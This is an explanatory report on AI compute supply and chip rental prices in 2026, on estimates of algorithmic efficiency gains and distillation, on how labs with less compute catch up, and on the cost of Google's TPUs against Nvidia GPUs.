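When compute is plentiful, an ageing chip gets cheaper to rent because newer ones do more work for the same money. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If rents followed this trend, the rent for an H100 would fall by about a third each year (1 / 1.49 ≈ 0.67). The 60% rise that SemiAnalysis found made the rent about 2.4 times as high as this simple rule predicts.

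Rents for newer chips rose even faster. Asianet Newsable reports that between January and October, rents rose 160% for Nvidia's H200 and 120% for its B200, compared with 35% for the H100. These figures come from the data company Ornn and reached the public through Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI.

In September, the H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on Ornn's market and the B200 for $6.75, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The B200 is closely related to the GB200, which does the work of 2.53 H100s by Epoch AI's measure. If the B200 is about as fast as the GB200, its renters paid $2.67 an hour for the work of one H100. Some customers may have chosen the H100 because they needed just a few chips or had software that already ran well on it, but many would probably have rented the B200 if they could easily get it.

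The exact size of the increase is uncertain. In mid-October, the H100 rental price was $2.74 an hour in one index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price in one sample was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Prices also change quickly. Ornn's H100 rate rose 22% in the month before its September reading.

Some of the demand is also precautionary. Hindustan Times reports that companies have contracted for more capacity than they need because they fear being unable to get it later. Some start-ups have overestimated demand for their products and had to resell the excess capacity. Rents could therefore fall sharply if these companies became less worried about future supply, even if no new chips were added.

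### What rationing reveals

Rationing is better evidence of a shortage in the strict sense than high rents are. A seller who turns customers away or limits their use leaves some demand unmet at the current price. High rents don't prove a shortage, since a company that pays enough may still get all the chips it wants.

There were many signs of a compute shortage in 2026. Anthropic began restricting use of its models at busy times in March, and by April its service had outages of around 30 minutes a day. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site for sharing code, stopped accepting new subscriptions for its AI coding assistant on 20 April. Amazon's chief executive said the company had nearly sold out of access to its Trainium2 chips and that customers had already reserved much of Trainium4, due in 2027.

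In March OpenAI closed Sora, its video-generation tool, to free compute for other work. Albergotti cites this as an example of the trade-offs companies were making because of the shortage. The closure is weaker evidence of a shortage than the caps on Claude, because a company may drop a less valuable product even when it can get more chips.

Disputes inside Google are also hard to interpret, because any company that gives its researchers compute without charging them will have arguments over who gets it. Hindustan Times' sources said that Google co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process for sharing out compute, and that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research.

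Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Meta, a competitor, for computing capacity, and Meta decided against it for the time being. SpaceX, another competitor, agreed to provide capacity, and the deal has grown since May. Anthropic has now committed up to $120.5 billion to the SpaceX deal over terms extending into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The cost should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic's whole compute bill for the third quarter of 2026.

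The visible compute shortage at Anthropic mostly affected customers, because demand for its coding tool, Claude Code, grew faster than the company could add capacity. Anthropic calls itself "compute-constrained", but that doesn't prove its research slowed down, and it may have capped customers' use to protect research. Still, many chips can be used for either research or serving customers, so running experiments while paying customers wait costs the company revenue. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that too little compute could leave it unable to train competitive models or serve its customers well. Records of delayed or cancelled experiments would show how much its research has already suffered, but outsiders don't have them.

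### Longer waits for larger projects

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that laboratories' compute would soon grow more slowly because larger projects take longer. Its estimates run from renting a few chips to building a new fab:

| Spending on compute | Main requirement | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
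| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Expanding a fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new cutting-edge fab | 4–5 years |

By these figures, lead time grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in scale. When Epoch AI made the argument, OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would push this back to around 2035.

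A long lead time does not slow growth if companies order far enough ahead. Epoch AI's argument therefore depends on investors wanting to see a return on one expansion before they pay for the next. Epoch AI expects them to wait because so much money is at stake and the returns are so uncertain.

So far, companies have been less willing to wait than Epoch AI expected. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026, and Anthropic has signed contracts worth many times its annual revenue. SK hynix's customers are buying memory for 2028, and ordering that early can keep an industry growing despite long lead times. Epoch AI also raised objections to its own argument. Builders can apply for permits before they have funding, projects like Colossus can finish faster than usual, and the extra delay might be only about four months for each tenfold increase.

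Still, data centres take time to build after contracts are signed. OpenAI's campus in Abilene is late, which is the kind of delay Epoch AI had in mind, and much of the capacity Anthropic has ordered is years away. The argument may prove correct about the delays even if it was wrong about the investors.

### Training runs are growing faster than chip sales

Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, while Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continue, the largest training run's share of the world's supply of new compute will double every year. If that share started at 1%, it would reach 64% after six years and 128% after seven, so at least one of the trends would have to change before then.

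The 1% is a convenient starting point, but it is the right order of magnitude. The 32,000 H100s used to train Llama 4 Behemoth were about half a percent of cumulative chip sales at the start of 2025. Those sales tripled during the year to about 20 million H100-equivalents.

The calculation compares a training run with the chips sold in a given period, but a run can also use chips from earlier years. If the installed stock keeps tripling each year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, the run's share grows by a factor of 5/3 a year and takes about eight years to go from 1% to 64%. A laboratory can also increase training compute by using the same chips for longer. The run's share would then grow more slowly than the calculation suggests, although a laboratory can't keep lengthening its runs indefinitely without delaying its products.

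But no laboratory could devote 64% of the world's compute to one run, because it also needs chips for experiments and customers, and so do its competitors. If a company had 15% of the world's compute and used a third of it for its largest run, that run would use 5% of the total. A run's share that started at 1% and doubled every year would reach that limit in less than two and a half years.

Both growth rates are uncertain. Epoch AI has little data on the training compute of closed models released after early 2025, and GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. Better software could reduce the need for larger training runs. Chip sales might speed up as new fabs open, or slow down if memory remains scarce.

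Epoch AI calculates that once the leading laboratories are using most of the world's compute, keeping up fourfold annual growth in compute would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The big cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. Epoch AI thinks spending could grow that fast only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster. If spending stayed flat, the world's stock of compute would still grow for years, but much more slowly than laboratories are used to.

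## How far better software makes up for less compute

A laboratory that can't get more chips can still improve its models by using the ones it has more efficiently. How much this helps depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. Published estimates of that growth range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year, partly because the evidence is poor and partly because researchers have measured different things.

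### Measuring what compute does not explain

Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers estimate how much of a model's improvement came from extra training compute and attribute the rest to better software. Cunningham and colleagues liken this to the way economists measure technological progress, as the growth in output that extra workers and machines don't account for. Both methods have the same weakness, because the remainder also contains the effects of anything else that wasn't measured. For AI models, that can include cleaner data, practice on questions that resemble the test, and mistakes in the compute estimates.

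The method is easiest to follow in the work of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They place models on a single scale of capability, using the approach behind the ECI but different units, and assume this relationship:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the software. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average across families of models that Meta trained at several sizes with the same methods and data, so that models within a family differ mainly in compute. Given this k, the estimated b of the leading models of each period rose by 0.297 a year. That has the same effect as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

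The answer depends heavily on k. Meta's Llama and Llama 2 families give values of 0.18 and 0.20, which imply that efficiency grows by a factor of 5 or 4 a year. The Llama 3.1 family gives 0.12, which implies a factor of 20, because a lower k means that extra compute achieved less and software must have achieved more. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 is different. When they also allow for statistical error, their range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

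Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how much progress would continue if training runs stopped growing. The leading models gained about 0.55 points a year on this scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held constant, better software would add about 0.3 points a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), a little over half as much. This assumes that laboratories would keep finding improvements at the same rate. It also assumes that the improvements work equally well in training runs of any size, which is doubtful.

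### From 3 times a year to 60

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho, gives the best-known estimate, a gain of about 3 times a year from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the first long pass through the data. Ho also led the sixfold estimate and wrote the 2026 review in which Epoch AI gives its best guess of tenfold, so the three figures are not fully independent.

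*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also published, gives the highest estimate. Scher takes a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and finds the first model to reach it. He then finds later models that reached the same score with less training compute, and measures how fast the minimum compute needed falls. Across many scores, it falls by a median factor of 16 a year and a weighted average factor of 57.

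| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, mostly pre-training | 6× | 1–50× | 15 months |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10× | 2–50× | 12 months |
| Scher | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–57× | 2–200× | 7–10 months |

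The last column is calculated from the gain per year. At threefold a year, for example, a tenfold saving takes ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1 years. The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because some are 95% intervals and others are 80%. Scher's range also goes with an overall guess of 20 times a year.

Part of the disagreement arises because the 2024 paper covers only the period before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI reports that, on some mathematics and science tests, the early reasoning models improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. However, these models use much more inference compute for each answer, so running them uses up part of the compute saved in training.

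Scher's figures are also higher because catching up is easier than leading. Unlike the leader, a developer that is catching up knows the goal is achievable, may know roughly how the leader reached it, and can train on text from a model better than its own. Catch-up speed helps predict how soon developers with smaller budgets will gain a capability, but it is weak evidence of how fast the best models would improve on a fixed amount of compute.

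Even as a measure of catching up, the 57-fold figure is uncertain. Scher's results for individual scores range from about 2 times a year to an implausible 30,000 or so. A critic commenting on the post suggested that the results came mainly from two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still thought the method unreliable but, taking Scher's data at face value, forecast a saving of about 13 times for the following year. Scher and the critic expected nearly the same result despite disagreeing about the method, which gives some support to a figure well above 3.

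Another flaw in statistical estimates is that they usually treat all laboratories as having equally good software at any given time. If the laboratories with the best software also have the most compute, the estimates attribute some of the gains from software to compute, and so understate software progress. If the laboratories with the least compute have the best software, the estimates overstate it. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of one of Epoch's published estimates.

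Comparing individual models avoids most of the statistics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as the much older GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From this and other GPT models, Epoch AI calculates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects two further figures, about 3 and 4 times a year, although the higher one is a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. "Several times a year" is therefore a fairly safe estimate, but the data can't show whether the gain is closer to 3 or 10, a difference that matters a great deal for forecasts.

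### Improvements that need scale

If better software made training ten times more efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Yet the two have fairly similar designs, and Epoch AI finds it hard to see how the changes between them could produce so large a gain. One explanation is that a few improvements become more valuable as training runs grow.

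*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tried to account for the 2024 paper's total, a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models and removed one modern improvement at a time. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together they made a modern network 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network commonly used for language before 2017. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better datasets and better ways of splitting text into units brought the total to about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

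The team then trained LSTMs and transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolated to the training compute of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, the trend gives a 352-fold advantage. A 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger network and more data adds a factor of 3.7, and all the other improvements add 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,400. Measured by logarithms, 88% of that gain comes from the transformer and the 2022 correction, both of which depend on scale.

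One discovery can look like years of steady progress. Suppose that two model designs start with the same error rate at the same compute, but each halving of errors takes ten times as much compute with the old design and five times as much with the new one. After one halving, the new design needs half as much compute as the old one. After five halvings it needs one thirty-second, and after ten about one-thousandth. Someone who compared the designs every year as errors fell would report rapid algorithmic progress, though nobody had improved either design. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes this as mistaking one algorithm's growing advantage for a series of new algorithms.

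The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but doesn't grow relative to an ordinary transformer, because they are always about twice as efficient as one. A developer that already uses a transformer gets none of that 63% growth without more compute.

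Small developers gain the least from better software. In training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20. That is less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware expected over the same time under Moore's law, the long-run trend towards cheaper computing.

The worked example in the table shows how much scale-dependence could matter. It compares the usual formula for capability, C = A × T, with the extreme alternative from Cunningham and colleagues, in which C is T times the smaller of A and T. Both A and T start at 10.

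| Stage | A | T | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Algorithms become ten times better | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Compute then doubles | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Compute reaches ten times its starting level | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

With the usual formula, making algorithms ten times better immediately raises capability tenfold. The same improvement doesn't raise capability at first with the alternative formula, but doubling compute afterwards quadruples it. Both formulas give 10,000 in the last row, so an observer who saw only the first and last rows couldn't tell which was right.

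Under the alternative, the standard method of calculating algorithmic progress, dividing C by T, can mislead. It gives 10 in both the first and second rows, so it misses the breakthrough completely. It then gives 20 in the third row and 100 in the fourth, so software appears to improve tenfold between the second and fourth rows, when only compute grew.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs, but they attribute this to laboratories' expectations. Laboratories have expected more compute every year, so they have looked for methods that suit large runs and had little incentive to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed amount. Academic groups with small budgets already do some of that work. If compute stopped growing, research might shift towards such methods and software progress might continue. This argument is plausible but untested,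 because no leading laboratory has had to work with a fixed amount of compute.

There are also doubts about the experiments. Their largest transformers had about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), a tiny number by current standards. Epoch AI described an earlier version of the study as "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude. Developers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTMs might reduce the gap. The study also ends in 2023. In February 2026 Epoch AI pointed out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Improvements that need scale can't easily explain that progress.

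### Better data

The other explanation for the million-fold gap is data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that most of the progress people credit to algorithms came from better training data, and objects to calling everything that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress". Early models learned from barely filtered web pages. Developers now filter heavily, choose the mixture of sources carefully, and add large amounts of synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want a model to do. They also pay a lot for training data. Surge AI, which sells it, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, according to Epoch AI.

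In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public model-building methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while updating the methods over the same period reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

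Using the newest text and the newest methods together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, well below the usual estimate of threefold. Over six years, that is about 15-fold, much less than the 44-fold gain that would come from multiplying the two separate gains (12 × 3.7), so the two overlap. Patel and Han expected a figure below the usual estimate, partly because their largest training runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP and would have missed improvements that need scale.

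For the same reason, the experiment probably understates the value of better methods. Many innovations in model design keep very large training runs from breaking down, a problem small runs don't have. Small models may also benefit more than large ones from careful filtering, because they have less capacity to waste on poor text. A large model can use lower-quality text, and filtering too strictly would force a developer to train on the same pages dozens of times. The result is good evidence that data mattered a lot in small training runs, but much weaker evidence about the frontier.

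Millidge also thinks the balance has begun to shift. DeepSeek's new attention mechanisms, Google's design changes and a new optimiser called Muon all change the algorithms themselves. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, started to work well partly because the algorithms improved and partly because better data had made models good enough to succeed at some of the tasks they practised on.

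If data is the main source of progress, software can improve without larger training runs, which supports the argument that compute is no longer the limit. But most of the public datasets that Patel and Han used are selections from the same archive of the web, and selecting from it more carefully can bring only limited gains. New data from people is expensive, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning.

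Generating synthetic data takes inference compute, which estimates of algorithmic efficiency normally leave out. An early example is DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, BERT, through a method called distillation. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's ability for about 3% of the training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce a capability, but the original model has to be trained first.

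### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

The estimates give a rough prediction of how far a laboratory with less compute should fall behind. In the formula from Ho and colleagues, a tenfold difference in training compute corresponds to 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 points of capability. Frontier capability rises 0.55 points a year. A laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' training compute and equally good software should therefore be about eight months behind, as long as its compute grows as fast as theirs. If its compute didn't grow at all, it would need about 15 months to reach the leaders' present level, and the leaders would have improved further by then.

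DeepSeek did roughly this well with its reasoning model R1, which came out within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as much. Epoch AI says laboratories with little compute can do better than their budgets suggest by discovering better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' outputs.

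Companies with less compute could get ahead only by discovering better methods, and Epoch AI concludes that discovery probably favours the companies with more compute. Scarcity does push researchers to look for savings, and a company with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. But testing ideas takes compute, and some of the best ideas show their value only at large scale. An OpenAI researcher who worked on GPT-4.5 has said that many innovations look good in small trials and then disappoint in large ones. Rich laboratories also pay more. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI developed transformer-based language models, the laws that relate model performance to scale, and reasoning models.

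Copying an advance is quicker than inventing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But even when a developer knows what to do, a new training run can take another three months. The leaders can copy too, especially from rivals that publish their work. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests copying has not saved them most of the cost of research.

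Training on a stronger model's outputs offers the largest saving. DeepSeek's own releases give an idea of what it can achieve. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with these results on a mathematics competition (AIME) and a set of difficult science questions (GPQA):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
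| Distilled Qwen, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The large student scores nearly as high as its teacher, but the smallest scores less than half as high on both tests. Distilled models may also do worse outside the subjects their developers chose. OpenAI's "mini" models, for instance, are often weak at recalling facts.

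Distillation takes little text; about 4 billion tokens, or word fragments, are enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens that way. Epoch guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. A fourfold saving would shrink a tenfold gap in compute to 2.5-fold and, by the same formula, reduce the expected delay from eight months to a little over three.

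Leading laboratories can also make distillation harder by keeping their best models private or offering them only to selected customers. Training on a stronger model's answers can't replace all of a laboratory's own training, because reasoning models seem to need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which they learn from their own attempts. Poorer laboratories still have to build the environments for this and find the compute to run it.

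### Export controls and open models

Many of the laboratories in this position are Chinese. United States export controls restrict their access to advanced chips, and China's own chip production is behind. Chinese companies can get around some of the restrictions by renting chips through cloud services or buying smuggled ones. As of April 2026, Epoch AI tentatively thought that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese laboratories had not changed much, and that this was why the capability gap had also stayed fairly steady.

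Chinese models would lag steadily if compute mattered and the ratio of American to Chinese compute stayed the same, but also if Chinese laboratories copied American methods after a fixed delay. A change in the ratio would be a better test, and one may be coming, because American companies are building data centres with millions of GPUs. If Chinese models fell further behind as that capacity opened, compute would be the likely cause. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap with the United States may be widening. He has a commercial interest in how people see his company, but this is awkward for him to admit. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and is less sure about the longer term.

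Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, have also lagged behind the best closed models by a fairly constant margin. Part of this lag is due to compute, since many open models come from Chinese companies, which have less access to it. Business decisions also play a part. Meta championed open models in 2024 and later moved towards closed releases, while the Chinese company Baidu moved from closed to open releases after the success of DeepSeek-R1. If a leading laboratory released its best model openly, the lag would disappear immediately, without any change in compute or software. The lag is therefore a poor measure of how well software makes up for missing chips.

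### A large cluster without the lead

SpaceXAI, previously called xAI, seems to be the opposite case. It has the largest known data centre, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 matched SpaceXAI's Grok 4 about a month later with around a fifth of the training compute. At sixfold progress a year, that fivefold difference equals almost eleven months of software improvement. Two laboratories can evidently be that far apart in software at the same time, so a bigger training run doesn't guarantee a better model.

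Still, Grok 4 was a strong model. Ho and colleagues give it 2.51 points, the same as OpenAI's o3, below GPT-5 (2.65) and above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (2.26). SpaceXAI started much later than its rivals and reached the frontier largely by building quickly and training on a huge scale. Extra compute seems to have made up for weaker software, though at great expense.

Despite its giant data centre, SpaceXAI also had the least total compute of the five laboratories in Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, little more than a third of OpenAI's. A giant data centre is useful for one large training run, but most research compute goes to experiments, which depend more on total compute. SpaceXAI's failure to take the lead is therefore weaker evidence against the importance of compute than it first appears.

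Anthropic is a better example of a company that has led with less compute. At the end of 2025 it had about 68% as much as OpenAI. If the same ratio held for training compute, Anthropic would be only about six weeks behind according to the formula from Ho and colleagues, and slightly better software or data could easily make up that gap. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute would be eight months behind, and no laboratory with so little has yet taken the lead and kept it.

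## How Google's TPUs work and what they cost compared with Nvidia's chips

A laboratory on a fixed budget can also get more compute by paying less for it. SemiAnalysis calculates that Google's TPUs cost much less to own than Nvidia's GPUs, and that the saving usually makes up for the TPUs' lower speed. The saving varies by job, and much of it comes from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin rather than from the chips' design.

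### Inside a TPU

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. One matrix holds the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the other holds the inputs, such as text converted to numbers. A TPU multiplies them in a systolic array, a grid of small units that each do one multiplication and one addition at a time.

*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, a SemiAnalysis report (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), describes how the grid works. The chip loads weights into the units and leaves them there while inputs stream in from one edge. Each unit multiplies an input by its own weight, adds the result to the total from the unit before it, and passes the new total on. Suppose two neighbouring units hold the weights 2 and 3 and receive the inputs 5 and 7. The first calculates 5 × 2 = 10 and passes it on. The second calculates 7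 × 3 = 21, adds the 10 and passes on 31. Neither has to save an intermediate result in memory, which would take much longer than the multiplication.

Each grid in Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, has 256 rows and 256 columns, according to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*. That allows 65,536 multiplications and additions per clock cycle, as long as the numbers arrive in time. Weights start in the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor, move to a smaller and faster memory on the chip, and then enter the grid. JAX's *How to Think About TPUs*, a guide to programming the chips, explains that the grid sits idle if HBM is too slow. This often happens when a model writes an answer, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for every new token. Serving many users at once helps, since the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them.

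An Nvidia GPU also has units that multiply matrices, but they work on smaller blocks, alongside many general-purpose processors. While a program runs, the GPU's hardware chooses what to do next and switches to other work when one piece is waiting for memory. On a TPU, Google's compiler, XLA, does more of this planning before the program runs, when it turns the program into instructions for the chip. Norm Jouppi (2021), a TPU architect at Google, describes a "compiler-controlled memory hierarchy", meaning that software decides in advance when to move data between the large memory and the small one.

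Planning in advance works well when the same big multiplications repeat millions of times, as in training, but less well for irregular jobs. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) write in *TPUv7*, an earlier SemiAnalysis report, that TPUs are slow at sorting and have trouble fetching data from scattered places in memory. Mixture-of-experts models need both, because the chips must sort words and send them to different parts of the network. Google has added separate units called SparseCores to the TPU to handle some of this work.

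A large grid also wastes computation on models whose dimensions don't fit it. One step in Meta's Llama 3 8B uses rows of 128 numbers, so the compiler fills the other half of a 256-wide grid with zeros, and at least half the multiplications are wasted. OpenAI's gpt-oss uses rows of 64, so at most a quarter of the multiplications are useful. A GPU wastes almost none on either model because its blocks are smaller. Google can choose dimensions for its Gemini models that fit the TPU, but a customer running somebody else's model has to accept its dimensions.

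### Thousands of chips on one network

Frontier models need many chips working together, and the speed of the connections between them can matter as much as the chips. Each Ironwood chip links directly to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, and the links at the edges wrap round to the opposite side, a layout known as a 3D torus. Each rack holds 64 chips in a 4 × 4 × 4 cube, and optical switches can join 144 of these cubes into a network of 9,216 chips. Most Nvidia systems join only 64 or 72 GPUs this closely, and data going further must use a slower network.

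The larger network helps most when a developer has to spread one model over hundreds or thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, because it offers more ways to divide the work without crossing a slow connection. It makes little difference to a model that fits comfortably on 72 chips. In slides from 2025, Jouppi reports that, by Google's own measurements, three-quarters of workloads ran with 99% scaling efficiency on up to about 3,000 fourth-generation TPUs, meaning that adding chips increased the work done almost in proportion. The optical switches also let Google route around a failed chip within seconds, without a technician changing the cables.

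Few jobs use all 9,216 chips. When Patel and colleagues wrote, Google supported groups of up to 2,048, and they explain that very large groups bring diminishing benefits because some part is more likely to have failed. Messages can also take a long route. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, a message travels at most halfway round each ring, so the farthest chip is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps away. Nvidia's switches connect any two GPUs in a rack in one step. Long routes matter more in serving a mixture-of-experts model, where any chip may need to send data to any other, than in ordinary training, where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours.

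### Separate chips for training and serving

In April 2026 Google announced two eighth-generation TPUs, the first time it had split a generation by purpose. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, describe the designs for Google:

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Large-scale pre-training | Post-training and serving |
| Peak speed with 4-bit numbers | 12.6 petaFLOP per second | 10.1 petaFLOP per second |
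| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM speed | 6,528 GB per second | 8,601 GB per second |
| Fast memory on the chip | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Network | 3D torus of up to 9,600 chips | Boardfly, up to 1,152 chips |

A petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations. Dividing each chip's peak speed by its HBM speed shows why Google wanted two designs. In the time it takes to read one 4-bit weight from HBM, the 8t can do about 480 multiplications and additions, and the 8i about 290. In training, the chip uses each weight on a large batch of text, so it has that much arithmetic to do for every weight it reads. A chip writing answers for a few dozen users has less to do per weight, so it benefits more from faster memory.

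The 8i also replaces the torus with Boardfly, a network that joins groups of closely linked chips with direct optical connections. This cuts the longest route between any two of 1,024 chips from 16 steps to seven. Both chips have built-in support for 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood lacks. Storing numbers in 4 bits instead of 8 doubles the speed of the grid, although it can make a model's answers slightly worse.

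Google claims that the 8t delivers up to 2.7 times as much training per dollar as Ironwood, its own older chip, and that the 8i delivers up to 80% more inference per dollar than Ironwood. Tom's Hardware notes that the new TPUs still trail the latest Nvidia and AMD chips in raw specifications. In mid-November 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still described the 8t and 8i as "coming soon", along with two variants that Google had announced that month, the 8tx for confidential data and the 8i Max. Kumari's *Google expands 8th Gen Tensor series with agents workload-focused AI chips* describes the 8i Max as two 8i chips in one package. Ironwood is therefore the TPU to compare with Nvidia's chips for now.

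Google doesn't treat TPUs as a complete replacement for GPUs. It was among the first customers for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to the Blackwell generation, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*.

### How a slower chip can be cheaper

A buyer comparing chips needs to know the cost of the work they actually do:

cost of useful work = total cost of ownership per hour ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

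Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculation. It is always below 100%, because chips wait for memory, for each other and for software. These invented numbers show how the formula works:

| | Fast chip | Slow chip |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of ownership per hour | $4 | $2 |
| Peak speed (petaFLOP per second) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 40% |
| Useful speed (petaFLOP per second) | 0.40 | 0.32 |
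| Hourly cost of one useful petaFLOP per second | $10 | $6.25 |

The slow chip does 20% less work in an hour, but each unit of work costs 37.5% less. That saving depends on good software. If the slow chip's utilisation fell to 25%, it would deliver 0.2 petaFLOP per second, and each unit of work would cost $10, the same as on the fast chip. Below 25%, it would cost more than the fast chip per unit of work.

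SemiAnalysis's figures for Ironwood follow the same pattern. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that an Ironwood chip cost Google about 44% less to own and run than Nvidia's GB200, while its peak speed and memory bandwidth were about 10% lower. At equal utilisation, useful work would cost Google about 38% less on Ironwood (0.56 / 0.90 = 0.62). Outside customers also pay Google's profit margin, so Patel and colleagues estimated these customers' saving on ownership costs at up to 30%. By the same calculation, useful work would cost them up to about 22% less.

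Most of the cost gap comes from suppliers' margins. Nvidia charges roughly four times what its hardware costs to make, and it earns a margin on the rest of the server as well as the GPU. Google pays a smaller margin to Broadcom, its design partner. A lower margin lets a laboratory buy more chips with the same money, but it doesn't relieve the packaging shortage.

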